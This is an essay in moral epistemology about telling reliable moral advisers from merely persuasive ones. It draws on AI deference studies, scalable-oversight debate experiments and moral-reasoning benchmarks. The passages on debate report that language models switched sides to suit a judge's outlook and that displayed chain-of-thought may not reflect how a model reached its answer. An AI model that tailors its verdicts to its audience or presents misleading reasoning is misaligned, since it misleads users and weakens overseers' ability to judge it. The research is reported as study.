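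Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by calculating how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, counting a small distance as conformity. But they say the predicted answers came from the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence. Taken literally, a small distance would then mean that a participant had resisted the AI. The interviews suggest the researchers meant the opposite, since participants who heard reasons often described the AI as knowledgeable about ethics, while those who heard answers alone tended to think it needed more training. Still, the result should be given less weight until someone repeats it with a clearer measure.

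The result, if right, may be compatible with the idea that people accept advice that seems good enough. Advice to sell a laptop to the highest bidder is ordinary, so it may seem acceptable without reasons. When a machine gives an answer that most people would reject and doesn't explain it, listeners may assume it has made a mistake. A sentence about reducing harm could remove that suspicion, even if listeners don't examine it closely. Reasons would then matter most when the verdict looks wrong, which is also when a persuasive but unreliable adviser would most need them.

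### What listeners screen out

These experiments suggest that people are better at rejecting terrible moral arguments than at telling good ones from adequate ones. This is a problem for the proposal to judge advisers by how they argue. If listeners accept any argument that meets a low standard, their acceptance is only weak evidence that an adviser is reliable (a likelihood ratio close to 1), unless unreliable advisers often fail to meet it.

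AI systems rarely make mistakes that an ordinary reader would notice. Landes and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4o to write about sentient laptops, and a system with poor moral judgement would normally still produce sensible-looking paragraphs. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or earlier models, which are now well behind the best available. Newer models will probably make even fewer noticeable mistakes, so checking for such mistakes will help the daughter even less in working out which systems judge well.

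Newer models may reach different verdicts from older ones. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If people rate advice partly by its verdict, ratings could differ between versions even if the quality of the arguments stayed the same.

The daughter may be more vulnerable than the participants were. Most of them probably had a fairly clear opinion about the laptop or the car, and in the third study the average answer before the advice was well on the altruistic side. She doesn't trust her own opinion about the promise. Landes and colleagues think people may be especially likely to defer on complicated questions in medical ethics, where the details are hard to follow and the outcome is uncertain. Her question is closer to those than to a choice between two offers for a laptop.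 But she has much more at stake and more time to think than someone completing an online survey, so she may read the advice more carefully.

She also can't rely on noticing when she has deferred. In the third study, participants mostly said that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change them. Being wary of AI advice may not protect her either. Aharoni and colleagues' participants were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice (2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5), but they had just preferred GPT-4's answers without knowing where they came from. As a simple precaution, she can write down her own answer and her reasons before she reads the system's. If her answer then changes, she can check whether she has learned a new reason or just seen a confident recommendation.

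### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems now show some of the steps that come before an answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and users often see only a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that these displays encourage people to defer:

1. The steps look like a person thinking a problem through, for example by making an assumption and then revising it.
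2. This makes it natural to treat the system as something that can reason and understand.
3. Many people also believe that machines are more objective than humans and know more.
4. So they take the system to be a better judge than they are, and accept its answer.

On this account, people defer to a system when it seems human and they also believe it is better at the task than they are. Seeming human is not enough, since people don't ask just any human to calculate the dose of a medicine. The display matters because it seems to show a capable mind.

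Lack and colleagues cite evidence mostly from medicine and did not run an experiment themselves. In one study they describe, some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and still reported that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, AI explanations made laypeople more likely to rely too heavily on the system, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. If people respond to moral advice in the same way, seeing an AI's reasoning would mislead them most when they are least able to check it.

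The experiments by Landes and colleagues give some reason to doubt the last step of this argument. Participants followed AdviceAI just as much after it had proved useless, so a belief that it was a superior judge can hardly have persuaded them. But AdviceAI displayed no reasoning steps before its answers. To test the argument properly, researchers could give people the same moral advice with and without displayed reasoning, and add a third version in which the displayed steps don't support the answer.

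Lack and colleagues point out that the reasoning steps a model displays do not always reflect how it reached its answer. The system may have been going to say that the promise had lapsed whatever steps it displayed. The display might seem to let the daughter watch the system work out its answer, which she could not do with Okoro, but she should not assume that it does. She can still read the steps as an argument and ask whether they support the conclusion.

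## Tests that are harder to pass by persuasion alone

People usually notice absurd moral arguments, but a fluent adviser with poor judgement rarely makes one. The daughter needs tests that such an adviser is more likely to fail than one with good judgement. Suppose, as before, that 18 reliable advisers and 48 unreliable ones in her town have impressed her. If 16 of the reliable advisers and 24 of the unreliable ones pass a further test, 16 of the 40 who pass are reliable. Passing therefore raises the chance that an adviser who impressed her is reliable from 0.27 to 0.40.

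In some fields, people can calculate how strong a check is. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who has to decide whether to accept an AI system's claim when she could not have produced the argument for it herself. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. Suppose a system claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of the organiser's requirements. If she checks one at random, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching a faulty schedule. She can do this without trusting the system or knowing how it works, and if she does it 60 times, a faulty schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing every check.

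Zhang and colleagues apply their method only to statements with a definite truth value that someone could in principle work out. Nobody can calculate the chance that a question about promises will expose a poor moral adviser. The daughter can only estimate it by considering how an unreliable adviser might pass.

### Arguing the opposite side

After Okoro argues that the promise no longer binds her, the daughter can ask Okoro to argue just as hard that it does. An AI system can do this in seconds. If both cases convince her equally, she would have been just as impressed by whichever one she had heard first, so being impressed gives her no reason to prefer either conclusion.

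A real expert can also argue both sides. Barristers do this for a living, and Mintz-Woo's weak experts can argue validly from several moral positions. If Okoro makes an excellent case for Marsh's view, that doesn't suggest she has poor judgement, and it may show that she understands Marsh's concerns. It removes one of the daughter's reasons for believing Okoro's conclusion without giving her a reason to reject it.

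The daughter still has Okoro's own verdict and Okoro's confidence in it. If Okoro thinks the promise has lapsed but is only 60% sure, the daughter learns that Okoro considers the question close. How much weight she should give this depends on Okoro's reliability, but the two speeches mostly showed that Okoro knows the arguments.

An adviser who wants to win can cheat by making a weak case for the other side. Marsh could tell the daughter whether Okoro had represented Marsh's view fairly. If the adviser is an AI system, the daughter can ask for each case in a separate conversation, so that neither contains any sign that she is comparing them.

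An AI system's choice of side may also depend on its audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded how four language models answered 145 moral and other contentious questions. They then asked each model which side it would prefer to defend before a judge whose outlook clashed with its earlier answer. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but did so much less when the researchers didn't describe the judge. Choosing a side to defend is different from giving a sincere verdict, but the daughter would still be wise to ask for the verdict before revealing her own view.

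The same experiment gives mixed evidence about whether an adviser's two cases will be equally convincing. A weaker AI model, acting as judge, sided with the debaters more often when they defended their original answers. But when a version of GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's original answer as clearer and more relevant. For a given question, the first judge also picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. It may have favoured the debaters' original answers because it already agreed with them.

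### Setting two advisers against each other

Goldman's test requires a rival who can expose a bad reply, which someone consulting a single chatbot doesn't have. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it at random.

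When the adviser disagreed with someone who had started with the wrong answer, it changed their mind about 75% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood against someone who had started with the right answer, it succeeded about 51% of the time. If the daughter were in their position and a lone adviser had just changed her mind, its success would favor its being right by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.75/0.51).

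A lone adviser that chooses its own side may be even harder to judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models as judges. The judges were about equally convinced when the adviser chose the right answer and when it chose the wrong one, a ratio of about 1. When a second model had to argue against the first one's choice, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

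Researchers study debates like these because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In an influential early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a science-fiction story that only the AI debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters.

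The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer. Khan and colleagues' starting figure comes from judges who had no help, and the other starting figures come from the judges' first answers.

| Experiment | With two debaters | With a lone adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (unseen story) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues (science and technology) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

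Debate did better than a lone adviser each time, but the recent gains are much smaller than those of 2024. In the 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges who abandoned that belief and guessed would have been right half the time, so part of the rise from 41% to 58% may reflect judges losing confidence in a wrong answer.

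Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result for the daughter is that, with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, whereas more persuasive lone advisers led to less accurate ones. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that their quotations were real. The researchers warn that without such a program, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Okoro and Marsh have no text to quote that would settle whether a refusal lapses.

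Debate also doesn't help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming and logic problems, another criticise its answers, and a weaker model judge whether the answers were correct. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

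The daughter could therefore make modest use of a second adviser by asking for one written criticism of Okoro's argument and then examining it herself. If the critic mentions the patient who refused a blood transfusion, she can consider what she thinks of that case. But she can't tell whether the critic is better than she is at recognising bad moral arguments, and that was one of the conditions for criticism to help.

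All the improvements in accuracy come from questions with known answers, where the researchers could check the judges' decisions against a story, a scientific source or a program's output. When Carro and colleagues staged debates about moral questions in 2025, they couldn't measure accuracy. So these experiments don't show whether debate improves moral judgements, although debate may at least raise an objection the listener had missed.

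In the debate experiments with human judges, both debaters were copies of the same model, so the winner was no more expert than the loser. The judges may have learned which answer was right, but they could not have learned which debater generally judges better, so the results do not support Goldman's inference that the better debater is more likely to be the expert.

A debate between two unreliable systems can mislead the daughter if both overlook the same thing. The 2026 experiment gives her some reason to choose systems from different developers. When AI judges discussed a debate, panels made up of copies of one model tended to lose correct minority opinions more readily than incorrect ones, while panels of different models tended to do the reverse. The evidence was stronger for panels of seven than for panels of three. She should also have both systems write their arguments before either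 sees the other's, because the judge in the 2025 experiment usually favoured whichever debater spoke second.

### Changing the case

The daughter can also alter her own case and ask an adviser again. She used similar cases when she tested Okoro for Hills's six abilities. A stricter method is to change one detail at a time and decide beforehand whether each change should affect the verdict.

In one altered version, a son made the promise to his mother, and everything else is the same. Okoro said it was permissible for the daughter to move her father, so she should say the same about the son and his mother. If she doesn't, she needs to explain why it matters that they are mother and son, and it's hard to see how she could.

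In the other version, the father still understands what a care home is and says every week that he doesn't want to live in one, so Okoro's reason for saying that his refusal had lapsed no longer applies. She could accept that the promise now binds the daughter, or she could say that the danger to the daughter's health is enough to release her from it anyway. If she says the second, the lapsed refusal mattered less than she had suggested. If she just repeats that the father's refusal has lapsed, she isn't responding to what has changed.

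This second version is a poor test of Marsh, who would probably say that the promise binds in both cases. Marsh's reason was that the father wanted the promise to hold once he could no longer speak for himself. To test whether Marsh's verdict depends on this, the daughter would need a version in which the father wanted the promise for a different purpose.

Testing an adviser on several altered cases can reveal more than testing on one. Suppose a reliable adviser handles each case well 95% of the time and an unreliable adviser does so 80% of the time. If the results are independent, the reliable adviser passes all five cases in a set of five about 77% of the time and the unreliable one about 33% of the time. Passing all five has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, compared with 1.2 for passing a single case. But if the daughter required a pass on all five, she would also reject almost a quarter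 of reliable advisers. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for factual checks, since each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

However, the results may not be independent. An adviser who carefully applies one mistaken principle will handle all five cases consistently, so the daughter will learn little more from five than from one. An AI system can also make its new answers fit its earlier ones. She can prevent this by asking about each case in a separate conversation and turning off any memory feature.

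AI systems seem to fail simple consistency tests fairly often. Carro and colleagues discarded 155 of the 300 questions in their 2025 experiment because at least one of the four models changed its answer when they reworded the question. That only took one model, so each must have been more consistent than this figure suggests, and newer models may do better. Philosophers' answers also shift with the order of the cases, so a system that fails may still be no worse than Okoro.

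### How researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI systems

Researchers evaluating AI systems can ask far more questions than the daughter can. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence. They argue that existing evaluations mostly check whether models agree with people about carefully chosen scenarios. A model could pass these evaluations by learning which answers are popular.

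The same worry motivates *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish "moral performance", the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from "moral competence", which also requires a model to produce those outputs because of morally relevant considerations. A system that released the neighbour from his promise only because most people would say the same has performed well, but it may go wrong on a case that people haven't discussed.

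One obstacle they describe, the facsimile problem, is that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning. They propose combining adversarial evaluations, which look for failures, with confirmatory ones, which look for positive evidence of competence. The altered care-home cases could serve both purposes. A change in the adviser's verdict is evidence against competence if only the parent's sex was altered, and some evidence for it if the father's understanding was.

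Haas and colleagues also point out that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose importance varies with context. This makes altered cases hard to design, because someone has to decide which changes ought to matter. The daughter can be confident that the parent's sex is irrelevant, but she is much less sure how much the father's lost understanding should count.

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas instead of its verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the responses and weighted each criterion by importance. For example, a response gains credit for identifying the relevant considerations or explaining how they bear on one another, and loses credit for harmful advice. An AI model checks which criteria each response meets.

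To test the criteria, the researchers asked experts to write good, mediocre and poor reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas. The three levels received significantly different scores. Other experts then wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference.

The researchers intended this result, because they wanted to measure reasoning without favouring a conclusion. It also means Marsh and Okoro could both score well while giving the daughter opposite advice. A high score is good evidence of weak moral expertise, but a system could discuss every important consideration and still give the wrong one the most weight.

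MoReBench found that models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well they did on its dilemmas. The daughter therefore shouldn't assume that a system reasons well about promises because it is very good at physics.

Moral competence also includes noticing what matters, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes this skill in its assessment of AI models. Written dilemmas often state every important fact, but the daughter may not know which facts about her family to mention. An adviser who asks whether her father ever talked about how the promise might affect her has noticed something that a polished answer to her original question could miss. Unreliable advisers can also learn to ask good questions, but they would still have to use the answers well.

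### Taking out the style

If GPT-4 beat the students in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment largely because of its style, a listener might judge arguments better with the style removed. The daughter could ask someone who doesn't know which adviser she prefers to rewrite both arguments as short, numbered premises and a conclusion. She would then judge the rewritten versions before rereading the originals.

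Take the adviser who sorts every family decision into loving or fearful, and who tells the daughter that she is keeping her promise only out of fear. In plain form, the argument is:

1. She is keeping the promise because she is afraid of feeling guilty.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what she would do only out of fear.
3. So she has no duty to keep the promise.

The second premise is clearly false. A man who returns stolen money only because he is afraid of prison still had a duty to return it. In conversation, she might have accepted the premise without noticing that the adviser was relying on it.

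Tests should also control for length, because an adviser who says more has more chances to mention something impressive. Khan and colleagues limited a lone adviser to 300 words per argument and each debater to 150, so that judges read the same amount in both conditions. *MoReBench* includes a length-adjusted score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters in its responses. A model that averages 0.6 with 2,000 characters receives 0.3, while one that averages 0.5 with 1,000 characters still receives 0.5. This stops models from gaining just by writing more, but it can also penalise a model that needed the extra space for an important point.

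Rewriting can also hide differences that matter. Whoever rewrites a bad argument may repair it by supplying a missing step, and an AI system is especially likely to do this. Okoro might have persuaded the daughter with a detailed description of a frightened man who no longer recognises his own kitchen. The description may be manipulative, but it may also have helped her see how much his present fear matters. If she finds an argument much weaker in plain form, she should check whether the rewrite removed something relevant along with the polish.

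Even a perfect rewrite leaves false moral premises in place, so an adviser who openly states a plausible but false premise will still pass. "A refusal lapses when the person who made it no longer understands it" is already a plain sentence, and the daughter still doesn't know whether it is true. Removing the style mostly protects her from advisers whose arguments depend on vague words or hidden steps.

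### Questions the daughter is already sure about

The daughter could also test an adviser on moral questions she can already answer. She might write down 20, some she is certain about and some she is only fairly sure about, and ask for a verdict and a level of confidence on each. An adviser that gets several of the questions she is certain about wrong is probably a poor judge. If it claims to be 95% sure on ten questions and is plainly wrong about three, she should also give little weight to its being 95% sure about her promise.

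One objection is that this test is circular. She has to mark the answers with her own moral judgement, so an adviser who shares her mistakes will score better than one who would correct them, as Pierson worried.

Nguyen's reply to Cholbi also applies here. The person seeking advice distrusts her judgement about the promise, but not about everything. She has good reason to be confident on questions where her view has survived years of reflection and people with very different outlooks agree with her. If she tests the adviser only on those questions, it is unlikely to score much higher by sharing her mistakes.

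In *Moral Expertise*, Jones and Schroeter (2012) offer another way to weaken the objection. They argue that philosophers have focused too much on experts' overall verdicts about what is right. They think moral expertise usually consists of several skills and covers a limited area, which makes experts easier to identify. The daughter could therefore test an adviser's skills separately, such as noticing who will be hurt or being fair to a relative who isn't there. The daughter may be able to judge both well even though she can't decide about the promise.

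These replies answer the charge of circularity fairly well, provided her judgement is sound on the questions she chooses. They don't help the enraged racist in Nguyen's example, who is sure of terrible answers and will judge advisers by them. They also don't show that an adviser who does well on easy questions will do well on hard ones. We can infer that a thermometer that is correct in melting ice and boiling water is probably correct in between, because we know how thermometers work. We know much less about how people or AI systems get from clear moral cases to difficult ones.

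A persuasive but unreliable AI system has an easier way to pass, because its training data includes the standard answers. It will condemn slavery and torture whether or not it can judge a case about a promise made to a man with dementia. The daughter should choose less familiar questions, perhaps from her own life, and describe them without hinting at the answer she expects.

The best questions are probably those that most people get wrong at first but that the person testing an adviser has good reason to be sure about. Perhaps she and nearly everyone in her family once thought her brother was cruel to refuse their cousin a loan, and she then learned that the cousin had asked him to refuse any loan during a gambling relapse. If she gives the adviser all the facts and it recognizes why the refusal was kind, it has done more than repeat a popular answer. But she may know only a few such cases,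 and none in which a promise conflicts with someone's health.

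## Learning from an argument, deferring to its author and granting authority

An adviser who passes all these tests may still be a poor judge. How much this matters depends on what the daughter does with the advice. If Okoro gives her an excellent argument that the promise no longer binds her, she could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the daughter does | What she needs to know about Okoro |
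|---|---|---|
| Learning from the argument | She assesses the reasons herself and changes her mind because of them. | Apparently nothing |
| Giving the opinion some weight | She counts Okoro's opinion alongside her own reasons. | That Okoro does better than chance on such questions |
| Deferring outright | She accepts Okoro's answer without seeing why it is right. | That Okoro is more reliable than she is on this question |
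| Granting authority | She supports letting Okoro decide for other families too. | Perhaps more than any fact about Okoro's reliability |

People often combine these responses. In an example from Landes, Francis and Everett, someone who wants a bike for a flat ride to work gives up the idea of a flashy mountain bike, partly because a friend has explained that it would be slow and uncomfortable and partly because they trust the friend. It is still useful to distinguish the responses, since arguing well may be enough to justify one but not nearly enough to justify another.

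### Judging reasons whatever their source

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deferring to a speaker from being inspired by one. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are wondering whether to go for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points out of the window, she can see for herself.

A speaker can inspire someone without knowing anything about the subject. In one example, Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij in which each tells the other that they messed up the statistics in their latest paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she realises she really has made a mistake. The three philosophers conclude that people can learn moral truths from an AI system in this way without worrying about its intentions or expertise.

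This suggests a reply to the persuasion confound:

1. The confound makes it hard to tell whether a speaker who argues well is a reliable judge.
2. A listener who assesses the speaker's reasons for herself does not rely on the speaker being a reliable judge.
3. So the confound does no harm to what she learns from the reasons.

A listener who does this has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. The reply seems promising for moral arguments because the daughter can at least understand them, whereas the councillor could not follow the engineers' arguments.

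Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can provide moral understanding. Many philosophers deny this, and share Hills's view that fully worthy action requires such understanding. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the listener's existing beliefs and reasons contribute significantly to the understanding gained. For example, Sascha already thinks it wrong to eat intelligent animals and can say why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. He can fit this into what he already believes, so he comes to understand why he shouldn't eat them.

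But Boyd thinks the speaker still matters. On his account, the listener has to regard the speaker as trustworthy, and loses the understanding if that trust goes. If Sascha found out that Audrey invents facts about animals, he would no longer have a good reason to think that cuttlefish are intelligent.

Boyd contrasts this with a student struggling to prove De Morgan's theorems, two basic results in logic. Her professor suggests trying a proof by contradiction, and the student works out the proof. She would understand the theorems just as well if the professor had not been listening and had said the first thing that came to mind.

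Boyd sometimes draws the line between the two kinds of case in the wrong place. He describes a girl, Sarah, who knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but has never thought about her brother's pain. She hits him, he cries, and her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd thinks Sarah would lose her new understanding if she came to distrust her mother. This is hard to believe, because Sarah has just seen her brother cry and no longer needs anyone's word that hitting hurts him.

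The contrast still helps the daughter, because she can ask whether she would have reason to believe each thing she learned from Okoro if Okoro turned out to be a fraud. She would have no reason to believe a claim such as that most residents settle within weeks. But she would still have reason to believe what she concluded from a case such as that of a patient who refused a blood transfusion before falling unconscious, because she can think about that case herself.

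### What a persuasive adviser leaves out

The logic student is in an unusually good position because she has a proof. If its premises are true and every step is valid, nothing the professor left out could make the theorem false. Arguments about what someone ought to do are rarely like this, since one more true consideration can change the answer.

Suppose that ten years ago the daughter's father turned down a flat next door to his sister, who had offered to look after him. He did so because his daughter had promised that he would never have to go into a care home. The daughter mentions this to Okoro as family history and has never thought it relevant. Okoro sees that it is relevant, because the father relied on the promise when he gave up his sister's help. But Okoro wants her to move him, so Okoro leaves it out of the argument.

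Everything Okoro does say about the father's needs, the daughter's health and the home is true. The daughter checks what she can and finds nothing wrong. She then considers whether the burden on her is serious enough to outweigh the promise, and decides that it is. If she had thought of the flat, she might have decided that it wasn't.

Leaving out the flat made the premise about weighing her health against the promise look more plausible than it was, but did not affect the premises she could check.

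A persuasive adviser can sway someone a great deal in this way without saying anything false. Suppose ten considerations of equal weight bear on the promise, five on each side. Okoro mentions four in favour of moving the father and one against. The daughter could weigh those five correctly and still conclude that the case was lopsided, because she would be treating them as a fair sample of what matters. Whether they are depends on how Okoro chose them.

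The reply to the persuasion confound therefore fails at its second step, unless the listener can think of the missing considerations herself. A person with good judgement often can, but the daughter asked for advice because she doubted her judgement on this question, so she has less reason than most to assume she would notice one was missing.

The reply still has some value despite her doubts. People are often better at recognising a relevant consideration than at thinking of one, and she would probably see why the flat mattered as soon as Marsh mentioned it. She can ask Marsh what Okoro has left out without first deciding which of them is the better judge.

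Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour AI advisers that question people, as Socrates did, over advisers that tell people what to do. Questions would keep the daughter thinking, but an adviser can also be selective about what it asks. It could ask about her sleep, her marriage and her bad back, but never about what her father gave up.

She may also think she has learned from an argument when she has really deferred to its author, as many people in the experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett seem to have done.

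Even so, learning from an argument is the safest of the four responses. If the daughter moved her father for reasons she can state, and her aunt then reminds her about the flat, the daughter can see which step to reconsider. If she had taken Okoro's word, she would not know whether Okoro had already allowed for the flat.

### Giving an opinion some weight

If the daughter assesses Okoro's reasons and remains unsure, she could treat the fact that Okoro holds this view as further evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives two accounts of how to do this when the adviser is an AI system that has proved more reliable than its user in some field.

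On the first account, AI preemptionism, the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended the same view about human authorities. The main argument for it concerns track records. Suppose a system reads scans correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. The doctor will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the system, but only 89% if she follows her own judgement in a random tenth of cases.

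But doctors do not choose at random when to overrule a system. If this doctor does so only when she has information the system lacks, such as that the patient has had an operation, she may do better than either of them alone. Lange worries that a system's good record will lead users to assume that it already accounts for whatever they know. He also argues that someone who gives up her own reasons and accepts an unexplained answer is left with no reasons. This second worry applies better to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will produce reasons for almost anything.

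Lange prefers a total-evidence account, on which the system's answer is one reason that the user adds to her own. By default she still defers to a system with a proven advantage, so in many cases the two accounts recommend the same answer. But she keeps her own reasons in play, and she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
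2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
4. She has a reason of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange's examples come mainly from medicine and finance, where people can check a system's past answers. If the daughter consulted an AI system about her promise, the first circumstance would already apply, since nobody has shown that any system is reliable on such questions. The third would apply if a second system that seemed just as good gave a different answer. The fourth would apply if she realised the system had ignored the flat. Lange suggests that a user in this position can give the system the missing reason and ask again, or weigh the reason herself. He thinks few current AI systems would easily meet his conditions for default deference, and an AI moral adviser seems further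 from meeting them than a program that reads scans.

The daughter could still give an adviser's opinion a little weight. On the total-evidence account, the weight depends on demonstrated reliability, so a good performance counts only to the extent that it is evidence of reliability. Suppose that in the town where 20 of the 100 advisers are reliable, reliable advisers answer questions like hers correctly 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Okoro's answer then has a 58% chance of being right before Okoro argues for it. If 60% of unreliable advisers can perform well, a good performance raises this to about 61%. Passing the further test, which 16 reliable and 24 unreliable advisers passed, raises it to 66%.

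Suppose the daughter's own reasons leave her 30% confident that the promise has lapsed. If Okoro performs well and says it has lapsed, her confidence should rise to about 40%, as long as Okoro's mistakes are unrelated to hers. That may make her reconsider, but it isn't enough to make her agree.

She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Okoro's reasons have already changed her mind, she should not then add the full weight of Okoro's opinion, because Okoro holds that opinion largely for those reasons. The opinion is further evidence only if it also reflects experience or judgement that Okoro has not put into words.

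### Deferring outright

Many philosophers who think people may defer on moral questions still find something regrettable about it. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, finds nothing wrong with it. He imagines that a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. Sreenivasan could offer the floor of his own small flat, pay for a hotel, or ask a friend with more space. He has no idea whether generosity requires paying for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity. Gina says the friend's couch is perfectly good. He believes her, although he cannot see why she is right.

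Critics say that someone who defers to Gina misses out on moral understanding. Sreenivasan agrees that understanding is valuable, but points out that the only options in this case are to defer to her, guess, or do nothing, and none of these would provide it. The value of understanding is therefore no reason to prefer guessing to Gina's answer.

This is convincing, and it would apply to the daughter if the care home wanted an answer by Friday and she still couldn't see which adviser was right. But Sreenivasan stipulates that he knows Gina is reliable, and the daughter doesn't know that about Okoro. If her own considered answer has a 60% chance of being right and Okoro's has a 61% chance, she gains almost nothing by deferring. She would gain much more if she knew that Okoro was right nine times out of ten, but she can't learn that from a good performance.

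Sreenivasan's defence of deference does not rely on Gina being good at arguing, because he denies that someone who judges reliably must be equally reliable at explaining her judgements. He also thinks it is easier to be a reliable judge of one virtue, such as generosity, than of what is right overall. The daughter could therefore defer to a kind friend about whether a way of telling her father would be cruel, and still decide for herself whether to move him.

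Frequent deference can do harm that is not apparent in a single case. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare frequent deference to relying on satellite navigation, which can weaken people's ability to find their way without it. Someone who asks an AI system about every moral problem may lose the practice she needs to notice when its advice is bad.

### Granting authority over others

So far the daughter has been deciding for her own family. Suppose the county proposes that Okoro, or an AI system, should settle every family dispute about a promise like hers, and that the families must obey. Supporters point out that Okoro has won every public debate on the subject.

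Philosophers call rule by people with superior knowledge epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the usual argument for it roughly as follows:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small group of people know those answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So that small group should rule.

Some democrats answer the argument for rule by experts by denying that political questions have true answers, and others by denying that a small group knows them. The political philosopher David Estlund is not satisfied with either reply. *Authority and Expertise* observes that if nobody were better than anyone else at answering political questions, it would be hard to make sense of how people criticise politicians and choose between candidates. Estlund instead argues that a person may know what others ought to do without having any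 right to make them do it. He calls the mistake of inferring such a right from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund (2009) requires political justifications to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He bases this requirement on one by John Rawls, who wrote of "reasonable" people, but uses "qualified" because it is blander and has fewer misleading associations.

Okoro's debates would not meet this requirement. Suppose 450 of the 500 people in the town hall think Okoro is the best judge, but a retired nurse thinks Okoro gives too little weight to what old people asked for when they were well. She has listened carefully and can explain her objection. If hers is a qualified point of view, the county can't justify Okoro's power over her by saying that Okoro judges best, even if no one else in the hall disagrees. Persuading everyone there, including her, would still not settle whether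 qualified people elsewhere could accept the justification.

Even if Okoro is right about every promise in the county, and the nurse is therefore mistaken, the nurse's point of view can still be a qualified one. Okoro's being right would give people good reason to follow Okoro's advice, but on Estlund's view it would not by itself give them a duty to obey.

Majority rule also makes some people obey decisions they reject. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, Estlund says expert rule differs by adding "invidious comparisons". A voter on the losing side has to accept the result, but not that the winners are better judges than she is.

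Whether Okoro meets the requirement depends on who counts as qualified. If even people with strange opinions count, hardly any government could meet it. If only people who recognise Okoro's expertise count, Okoro meets it automatically. Someone who thinks old people's wishes never matter may well be unqualified, but the retired nurse doesn't seem to be.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan defends expert rule against Estlund. He argues that even if restricting the vote to competent people is unjust because it violates Estlund's requirement, letting everyone vote is also unjust, because people have a right not to be subject to an incompetent electorate's decisions. He concludes that restricted voting is the less unjust of the two. The reply has some force, since a family that suffers from a foolish decision may not be consoled that everybody had an equal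 say in it. But it would not help Okoro unless someone showed that Okoro was competent, and winning debates is weak evidence of that.

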